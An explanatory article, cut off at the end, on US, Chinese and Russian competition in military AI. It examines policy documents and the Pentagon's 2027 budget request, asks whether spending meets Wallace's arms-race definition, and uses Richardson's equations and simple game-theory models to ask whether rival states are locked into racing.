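# Military AI competition between states: the arms race debate, the pace of adoption, and the limits set by chips and data

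## What are states competing for in military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is machine-learning software that armed forces use. Machine-learning programs learn their behaviour from many examples, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. Military AI includes both an assistant that drafts emails for a supply clerk and a drone that steers itself into a tank. Since about 2017, several governments have presented their work on this software as a contest with other states, and the United States government openly calls it a race.

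It is hard to tell which state is ahead in military AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy as electricity is, and private companies build most of the best systems. Nobody can count military AI the way naval attachés once counted battleships. A state may also lead in one military use of AI and trail badly in another.

The United States and China are the largest competitors. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) buys from them. China also has strong AI companies, and it has the world's biggest small-drone industry. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the ruling Communist Party. Russia and Ukraine have much smaller AI industries but a lot of experience using AI in the full-scale war that began in February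 2022. Israel has used AI in its recent wars, and Britain, France, India, South Korea and Turkey have their own military AI programmes.

### Five uses

The mildest use is office work, such as drafting, summarising, searching and writing code. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website, gives staff access to commercial chatbots for these jobs. According to a January 2026 press release from the Department of War, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the site offers models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to all of the department's more than three million personnel.

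States also want AI for intelligence analysis, because drones and satellites record far more video than analysts can watch. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses image-recognition software to mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, so that analysts can start from the marks instead of hours of raw video.

Planning and targeting support is closer to violence because the software proposes actions to commanders. The Israeli military has said that its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) quickly recommends targets, which human analysts then review.

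Autonomous vehicles and weapons carry out part of a mission themselves. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a small module for cheap attack drones. A pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects the target on the screen. The module then keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link.

The last use is cyber operations. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and helps to protect military networks. In August 2026 it was using Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) cites officials who said the agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

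These uses overlap. Maven began with video and now also helps officers choose targets. The distinctions still matter for judging evidence, because a mistake in a target list can kill a family, while a mistake in a summary wastes someone ten minutes. Similarly, a military's success in giving every clerk a chatbot is little evidence of whether its drones can navigate through jamming.

### What the software runs on

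Military AI needs chips, data, models, skilled people and electricity. How much of each a state needs depends on whether it is building a model or running one.

To train a model, a computer works through enormous numbers of examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its next guesses. Training a leading language model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in a question or an image and produces an answer. A single inference needs little processing capacity, but answering questions from three million people all day needs a lot. Engineers call the processing capacity used for both training and inference compute.

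A jammed drone cannot send its video to a data centre for analysis, so its model has to run on a small onboard chip with little battery power or cooling. This is called edge computing, and vehicles and field units need it for the same reason. Only a small model fits on such a chip, so designers usually train it for a narrow task, such as keeping a moving truck in the centre of the picture. An office assistant, by contrast, needs a large general model and a lot of data-centre capacity, but no combat footage.

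AI also depends on electricity, an input that outsiders tend to forget. In its online summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that America's "path to AI dominance" depends on changing this.

The American government does not own the AI models it uses. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of American policy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, observes that the security agencies are among the largest customers of a technology they did not design and cannot replicate. A state in that position bargains with its suppliers while it competes with its rivals, and the bargaining can go badly. After Anthropic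 refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In July 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now.

### What the United States government wants

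The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed three days after returning to office that January, makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "sustain" implies that the United States is already dominant. The order concerns the whole economy, and it lists national security third among its purposes, after human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

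Six months later, the wording had shifted to a country "in a race to achieve global dominance", as the Action Plan of July 2025 puts it in its opening, implying that the United States does not have it yet. Trump went further in the foreword, calling it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted by Computer Weekly. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints parts of the plan's introduction with comments by the center's experts. Winning matters, according to the introduction, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The introduction gives the space race as the precedent.

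The plan calls for the military to adopt AI "aggressively" to keep its "global military preeminence", and says this use must be secure and reliable. The fuller text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies) recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. It also recommends that the Pentagon get data centres that can withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. The text says experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

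Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned these aims into orders on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum to senior commanders and officials, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It sets the department the goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The phrase "AI arms race" appears in a paragraph on why the department should buy software in interchangeable parts, and the word "race" appears throughout. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth predicted that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". He used the slogan again when introducing the team in charge of the work, saying "Speed wins; speed dominates" (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

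In the memorandum's most debated sentence, which is in the same paragraph, Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". In AI research, alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, estimate either risk or distinguish between uses. His judgement is easy to accept for an office assistant, but it needs an argument for software that proposes targets, and he did not give one.

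Its orders are more specific than its reasoning. They begin with seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge brings elite combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI-enabled forces and against them.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for managing battles. Its range runs from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.
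- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence. Its official description, which promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", gives little idea of the product.
- GenAI.mil is the chatbot site.
- Enterprise Agents applies AI agents to office procedures.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month. The leader had six months to produce a first demonstration with real users. Every military department, regional command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to start soon after these.

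Hegseth also ordered that the department's users get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that couldn't meet the schedule would probably lose the sale. The memorandum gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive non-statutory requirements, which are the department's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. Its list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring procedures, security approvals, testing and certification. The testing rules presumably exist for a reason, but an official who wants to move faster can ask the board to waive them.

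Two other orders concern the inputs to military AI. Hegseth counted "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among the country's advantages, and ordered officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office to justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services also had to permit "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

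Congress has moved in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University, notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 includes AI and autonomous technology in a range of programmes.

In June 2026, a newer and higher-ranking document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), partly changed the tone. In it, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", but the memorandum also requires every AI system the security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to what researchers mean by alignment, so the president required the quality that Hegseth had been willing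 to trade for speed.

Klare and Horowitz disagree about how much this matters. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration taking a more custodial stance after giving technology companies considerable freedom. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. The text supports a modest version of Klare's view. It revokes Biden's memorandum and leaves Hegseth's in force, but it also obliges Hegseth to align the department's guidance with the new requirements.

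The Pentagon has kept reorganising since. Its AI office, to which Hegseth gave most of the January tasks, is now the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes the change as a rebranding on the president's orders. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a planning memorandum, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that gives 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. Congress still has to authorise the command. Part of its mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. Doing that well is different from having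 the most capable model, and it depends more on factories.

### What China and Russia want

Chinese official texts use the term "intelligentised warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*). PLA writers divide modern war into stages according to what gives an army its advantage. In mechanised war it was engines, armour and firepower, and in "informatised" war it is networks that let sensors and weapons share data. In intelligentised war, the advantage goes to the side whose AI interprets the data faster, helps commanders decide and directs unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says that war is moving towards the informatised form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

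The white paper also sets targets for the PLA to largely complete mechanisation by 2020, "basically" complete its modernisation by 2035, and become "world-class" by the middle of the century. In 2020 the Communist Party added a target date of 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, and called for mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation to proceed together. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These target dates apply to the modernisation of the whole force, not to AI alone.

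"World-class" is vaguer than "dominance", perhaps deliberately. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist who studies Chinese strategy, argued in *China's "World-Class Military" Ambitions* (2020) that the phrase expresses a wish to be among the best armed forces, not a plan for global military primacy. The white paper says that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and warns of "technology surprise". But Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some PLA strategists saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States, whereas earlier technologies had only let China follow.

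The Chinese State Council's civilian AI development plan of 2017 aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the armed forces to share in the results. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares China's AI action plan of 2025 with its American counterpart and judges that both address the same global audience and show how each government defines leadership. Both governments remain open to some agreements despite the competition. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

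In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which became the most quoted line in the debate. He added that he did not want anyone to hold a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led, but people who quote him usually leave this out. By 2023 he was expressing the worry more plainly, calling the dominance of foreign AI systems inside Russia dangerous and unacceptable. Russia's military aims have centred on drones, and in 2025 it set up a separate branch for unmanned systems, a year after Ukraine did.

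### Three aims under one word

Officials use "race", "lead" and "dominance" almost interchangeably, yet the words cover three aims that differ in what would satisfy them.

A state that only wants to avoid falling behind is satisfied as long as no rival has a lead large enough to matter in war. All competitors can achieve this at once. The Chinese white paper's complaint about lagging and Putin's complaint about dependence both reflect this aim, as does more of the American programme than its language suggests. Hegseth's 30-day rule measures the Pentagon against the date a model becomes available to the public. In June the White House described the purpose in similar terms, as closing the gap between what is available to the public and what national security staff have. Here the government is trying to keep up with ordinary customers, and Chinese progress or failure would not change that target.

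A state can be ahead only relative to others, and it can lose that lead. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that the United States must "build on its lead" and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", describing a lead that the military has to keep renewing. Only one state can lead in a given use at a time, but different states can lead in different uses.

Supremacy means a lead so large that rivals cannot contest it. The American texts come close to claiming it with references to "unchallenged" dominance, an "enduring" advantage and, in the Department of War press release, the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". The Chinese and Russian statements above contain no equivalent, which is evidence of what those governments are willing to declare but only weak evidence of what they want. Supremacy is also the only aim that rules out even the most modest aim of every other state,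 because a rival that keeps up is already contesting the lead.

The American documents are inconsistent on this point. The space race effectively ended when astronauts landed on the moon, so a state could win it and stop. The race in Hegseth's memorandum continues "for the foreseeable future", with no finish at which a lead becomes permanent. The memorandum does not address whether a permanent lead is possible, and its orders do not depend on the answer, since a government that only wanted to keep pace could have issued the same seven projects, 30-day rule and waiver board.

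Officials have asked for measurements of AI adoption, which would not establish supremacy either. Hegseth ordered monthly figures on how fast the department deploys AI and how much its staff use it. In the Action Plan, the White House asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for regular assessments of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have each adopted AI tools for national security. Such figures could show that the country is behind, level or ahead, but none of the four documents contains a test for when a lead has become one nobody can challenge.

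## Does the competition meet the definition of an arms race?

Political scientists define an arms race in a way that anyone with access to military budgets can check. By that definition, the United States and China were not in an AI arms race in December 2026. However, the Pentagon had asked Congress for enough money that the United States would meet its part of the definition if Congress approved the request.

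### Wallace's test

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Michael Wallace (1979) distinguished arms races from the ordinary growth of armed forces so that he could study whether arms races make war between major powers more likely. He required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations. The rivalry must cause this growth, so extra spending to please shipbuilders or win an election does not count. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

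Wallace treated military spending growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 percent a year and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about 16 years at the normal rate, about seven years at 10 percent, and about three years at 25 percent.

Wallace built an index of arms races by smoothing each state's military spending over time and multiplying the two growth rates. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised the index and Wallace's coding of the disputes, then tried to replicate the result. In his version, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race led to war, compared with 9 of 73 without one, a difference too small to establish a link. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*,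 combined the rival measures and samples and found that arms races were associated with escalation, though less strongly than Wallace had thought. People who call something an arms race usually mean to warn of war, and this research is the evidence for that warning. But it concerns total military budgets, so it does not necessarily apply to software.

### Richardson's equations

Wallace's test detects abnormal growth but does not explain why it would continue. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pioneer of weather forecasting, had worked on that problem between the world wars. Let *x* and *y* be the yearly military spending of two states. Richardson wrote:

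dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state's spending changes. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending, while *a* and *b* measure fatigue, or how much a state's own military costs slow further increases. The last terms, *g* and *h*, represent grievances and ambitions that would push spending up even if the rival had no army.

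Spending settles at a stable level if the product *ab* is larger than the product *kl*, because fatigue then outweighs reaction. If *kl* is larger, each increase provokes a bigger one and spending grows without limit.

Suppose both states have a fatigue of 0.2, a reaction of 0.1 and a grievance term of $10 billion a year. Each state's spending then settles at $100 billion, where reaction and grievance each add $10 billion a year and fatigue removes $20 billion. If the reaction of both rises to 0.3, spending has no stable level, and its growth rate approaches a little over 10 percent a year, which happens to be close to Wallace's threshold.

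A spiral requires each state to react to the other. If the second state ignores the first, *l* is zero, and so is the product *kl*, however strongly the first state reacts. The first state may build up heavily, but it eventually stops adding arms.

Richardson's equations are hard to fit to real budgets. In *Econometrics and Arms Races*, Rattinger (1976) reviewed attempts to do so and concluded that statistical methods had mostly contributed estimates of the coefficients. He also discussed several problems with producing those estimates. Those researchers had long series of military budgets, but only a few scattered figures exist for military AI, so Richardson's model is more useful here for stating the question than for calculating an answer.

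### Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the department's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied Wallace's test and concluded that there was no AI arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policies, but argued that they did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of just over $700 billion. Scharre thought even this crude estimate showed that spending was nowhere near the level of an arms race.

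He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that a state that modernises its forces with it is not automatically racing, even if it has a rival in mind. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, makes the same objection and points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. He adds that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a careful selection can support any story about who is ahead.

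The argument about money is stronger than the argument about weapons. Wallace measured military spending, which includes a data centre paid for by the Pentagon just as it includes a barracks. General-purpose technology has also played a part in earlier arms races. Before 1914, France lent Russia money for railways that would speed up Russian mobilisation against Germany, and German planners treated those railways as a threat even though they also carried grain.

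Scharre's argument for excluding private investment is stronger. Most of that money has nothing to do with arms, and because companies do most of the spending on AI, counting it would greatly inflate the totals.

### The American request for 2027

Scharre's figure is now seven budgets old. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a total request of $1,450 billion. News reports usually say $1.5 trillion, which includes defence work in other departments, such as nuclear weapons at the Department of Energy. One section of the request, on new technology and autonomy, has four lines:

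- $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, mostly data-centre capacity
- $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", with the details classified
- $0.5 billion for the pace-setting projects that Hegseth ordered in January
- $53.6 billion for drones, under the name Drone Dominance

The three AI lines total $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the request. Adding the drones brings the total to $102.5 billion, or 7.1 percent. The 2020 figure, from seven years earlier, was $5 billion. The AI lines alone are 9.8 times that, which is compound growth of about 38.5 percent a year. With the drones, the total is 20.5 times the 2020 figure, or 54 percent growth a year. Adjusting for inflation lowers both rates by a few percentage points, but they remain far above Wallace's 10 percent.

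A figure like 54 percent is not decisive, because the 2020 estimate covers only research and development, while the 2027 budget lines also cover equipment, construction and operations. The starting point is also uncertain. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put American military AI contracts in fiscal 2020 at roughly $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, with autonomous vehicles counted separately. A smaller starting figure makes growth look faster. However, the 2027 lines omit any AI spending in the ordinary part of the budget, which makes growth look slower.

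Much of the drone budget goes to things that are neither AI nor drones. According to the Department of War, $13.5 billion is for logistics, including leased sites and container platforms, and $14.4 billion is for defence against enemy drones, together just over half of the total. Another $4.3 billion is for personnel, training and upkeep, and $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned systems and signalling demand to manufacturers. Only $4.5 billion is clearly for the software that lets autonomous systems work together. Many of the drones will presumably have a human pilot on a radio link, as most drones in Ukraine do.

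The result depends even more on when the money is spent. The department calls the drone line a "multi-year investment", and data centres also take years to build. If the department spent the $48.9 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $9.8 billion a year. That would be 0.7 percent of the 2027 request, the same share that Scharre found for 2020, and the growth rate would fall to Wallace's threshold.

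| Lines included | Amount in a year | Share of request | Implied yearly growth since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lines | $48.9 billion | 3.4% | 38.5% |
| AI lines and software for collaborating drones | $53.4 billion | 3.7% | 40% |
| AI lines and all drone money | $102.5 billion | 7.1% | 54% |
| AI lines, spread over five years | $9.8 billion | 0.7% | 10% |

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon team that tests drones and the software for coordinating them, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070 percent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That percentage overstates the growth in drone funding because other parts of the department held most of the drone money in 2026. A fairer comparison uses the Pentagon's whole request for autonomous systems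 and counter-drone weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* gives the 2026 request as $13.4 billion for the former and $3.1 billion for the latter. The comparable figure for 2027 is about $75 billion, though it includes some munitions, so the Pentagon asked for roughly four and a half times as much as the year before.

Wallace himself measured total military spending, and the proposed American increase is large by that measure, whether or not any of it goes to AI. Trump's budget sought 44 percent more in one year, for a total of $1.5 trillion, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). However, $350 billion of that depends on a separate bill. Without that bill, the figures imply a rise of about 10 percent before inflation, which is close to the threshold but probably below it in real terms.

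### What Congress had enacted

The $350 billion includes all four AI and drone lines and all but $1 billion of the DAWG's money. The administration wanted Congress to pass this part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Pentagon officials said they chose this route partly because the money would be flexible. The route was also risky, and by early December 2026 it had not succeeded.

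In July, House Republicans proposed a package with $60 billion for defence, about $290 billion less than the White House wanted, according to Mesa. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. Hegseth was still asking for the drone money in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). After the Republicans lost the elections, Trump urged the Senate to act before Democrats took control of Congress in January. House Republicans told Santaliz that the full package had no chance of passing without spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

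The ordinary defence budget was not law either. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October under a stopgap that ran to 11 December. Stopgaps normally hold programmes near the previous year's rate, which for the DAWG means hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released its next measure, with full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans but not for the rest of defence (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which is the text of that measure, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027.

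The Senate Appropriations Committee had drafted a smaller alternative. Its *Defense, 2027* allots $6.2 billion to drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG. That $3 billion is a small fraction of the request but more than 13 times what the group received in 2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee also complained that one-time money discourages companies from investing in production, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

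Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if budget reconciliation failed. American forces could then acquire autonomous systems quickly while the total budget grew at an ordinary pace, which Wallace would call modernisation.

### China's spending

An arms race requires a second state whose spending is also growing abnormally fast. China's announced defence budget rose by 6.8 to 7.2 percent each year from 2021 to 2025. Chinese inflation was low for most of that period, so the real rates were similar, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold.

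China's announced military budget omits some spending. In its 2024 report on the country's military, the Pentagon estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 percent higher than the announced figure. But total spending is growing faster than the announced budget only if the hidden part is growing faster than the published part.

China's official military budget grew by more than 10 percent in almost every year from 1990 to 2015, but American military spending was falling during the last few of those years. Now the United States is the one seeking an abnormal increase. Wallace's definition requires simultaneous growth, and the two states have arguably been arming fast in different years.

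Wallace's index multiplies the two states' growth rates, so one state's surge can score higher than a real race. A 44 percent American increase and a 7 percent Chinese one score 308, while two states growing at 10 percent each score only 100. Wallace smoothed his figures over several years, which would reduce the effect of a single year's jump, but his written definition is safer to use than the index.

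Evidence on China's military spending on AI alone is thin. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that China spent between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018. *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 purchasing records published in 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems, about the same scale as American contracts at the time. The records exclude the most secret purchases, so the true figure was probably higher.

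These estimates use different methods, so the difference between them does not measure growth. They are also old. If PLA spending on AI had grown by 10 percent a year from $1.6 billion, it would have reached $2.8 billion by 2026. At 38.5 percent a year, the growth rate in the American request, it would have reached about $11 billion. Public evidence does not show which figure is closer to actual spending, so a Chinese surge in military AI spending is possible but unconfirmed.

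### Is the rivalry the cause?

Suppose Congress had approved the whole request. Wallace would still want to know whether competition with China caused it.

Some evidence suggests that it does. The DAWG took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme meant to supply thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Senate Appropriations Committee names China first among the adversaries it cites to justify its bill. In his January strategy, Hegseth promises to update models faster than the enemy can adapt, which implies a contest with an opponent that reacts.

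The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which the Pentagon published in January, ranks defence of the American homeland first and deterring China second, which makes it hard to treat all US military AI spending as a response to China. But the ranking is weak evidence of where the money goes, because a second priority can still account for most of a budget, and nobody has broken down the AI spending by opponent.

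Wars elsewhere have also driven the demand. When DefenseScoop asked a general about the drone request, he pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with other drones cheaply and in large numbers. The United States was also at war with Iran in 2026. *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), a government release carried by Newsroom America, describes a delivery of about $782 million of equipment to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The delivery included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones.

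Industrial policy is another factor, one Wallace would have set aside as a domestic force. The Department of War says the industrial part of its $350 billion request supports Trump's "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". That part includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, almost exactly as much as the AI budget lines. Some of this spending serves competition with China, since the stated aim is to rely less on foreign suppliers, but some would appeal to a president who wanted factories even if the country had no rival. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the American increase belongs to *k*, Richardson's term for the reaction to a rival, and how much to *g*, his term for the push that exists regardless.

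China's coefficient is also hard to estimate. The announced growth rate of its military budget hardly changed from 2021 to 2025, although American plans and export policy changed a good deal. China may react weakly to American budgets, but it is equally possible that officials publish a steady figure and react through spending that outsiders cannot see.

### A looser definition

Scharre has kept his view. In October 2025 he discussed military AI with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose summary describes the relationship between the United States and China as an "adoption competition". He put AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That was before the 2027 request, but his argument does not depend much on the percentage. He said that in earlier military revolutions, working out how to use a technology, such as the tank, mattered more than having it first or even having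 the best version. By this reasoning, spending is the wrong measure of who is winning, because a military can buy a great deal of AI without changing how its units work.

If spending is a poor measure of competition in AI, a test based only on spending may miss a real race, which can support using a broader definition. In a 1958 essay, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote of arms races in which two states' military preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated", and he set no minimum growth rate. He also distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the same forces, from qualitative ones, in which they replace old weapons with new kinds. Military AI looks much more like a qualitative race. Huntington thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war, partly because they strain budgets less and partly because each new technology gives a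 state that is behind another chance to catch up.

Scharre also accepts a wider sense of the term, borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey evolve faster legs or better camouflage in response to each other. He thinks militaries could enter an "arms race in speed", with each automating more decisions because the other has, and neither gaining an advantage. This would be a form of the security dilemma, where one state's precautions make others less safe. Wallace's method would not detect such a race, which could happen through software updates that cost very little.

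The United States and China probably meet Huntington's definition, since planners in each country study the other's forces and write their own plans in response. But the definition also covers India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, and most other pairs of armed rivals in most years. Wallace and Diehl counted wars that followed rapid growth in military budgets, so a writer who uses Huntington's broader definition can't cite their results to claim that military AI is making war more likely. That claim would need evidence about how the two governments react to each other.

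## Are rival states locked into racing?

Officials who say their country has to race usually mean that its rival will press ahead regardless, so holding back would only give the rival the lead. Whether they are right depends on what each state stands to gain and what it believes about the other, and the answer differs between uses of military AI.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. Suppose a navy expects jamming and installs software that lets its drones finish an attack without a radio link. A neighbouring country now faces drones it cannot jam, so it buys some of its own, and both countries end up more exposed than before despite the money they spent.

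Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive military AI are certainly hard to tell apart. The software that steers an interceptor into an incoming drone can also steer an attack drone into a truck, and an observer cannot see the difference. It is much less clear that AI favours the attacker, since cheap self-guiding drones threaten an advancing tank column as much as the trenches in front of it.

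Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, raised an objection that Scharre discusses in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. When a state makes its rival insecure, the harm to that state comes from the rival's response, which can cancel the gain or leave both worse off. The insecurity itself is not a loss to the state and may even deter an attack. Glaser argued that in some situations a state does best to arm even though its competitor will arm in reply. For example, if a neighbour wants a country's territory, restraint would leave the country weak without making the neighbour any friendlier. In other situations, the state would do better to hold back or negotiate. An arms race therefore does not prove that either state made a mistake, and a state that says it had no choice is sometimes right.

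### A game with two states

A simple game shows when two rival states are locked into racing. A state "holds back" if it tests its military AI fully and keeps people in charge of force, and "races" if it gives up some of that testing or human control to deploy systems sooner. Each state chooses without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
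|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
| State races | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

If a state gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back, racing is always the better choice. Holding back would get it 3 instead of 4 if its rival also held back, and 1 instead of 2 if its rival raced. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because a state would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

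If racing alone is worth only 2.5, the state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing is worth an average of 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better when 1.5*p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above two thirds.

Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Two states in a stag hunt can end up racing even if both would prefer not to, because each doubts the other will hold back. But reassurance can end the race, which it can't do in a prisoner's dilemma.

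The two-thirds threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 2.5 to 2.9, a state needs to be 91 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If that payoff stays at 2.5, but a state that holds back while its rival races can catch up quickly and so gets 1.8 instead of 1, it needs only 29 percent confidence.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can sustain restraint if they play repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each will race permanently once it sees the other race. A state that breaks the truce gains one point this year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). It does at least as well by keeping the truce if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival needs five years to notice the cheating, the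 state has to value each year at least 87 percent as much as the year before.

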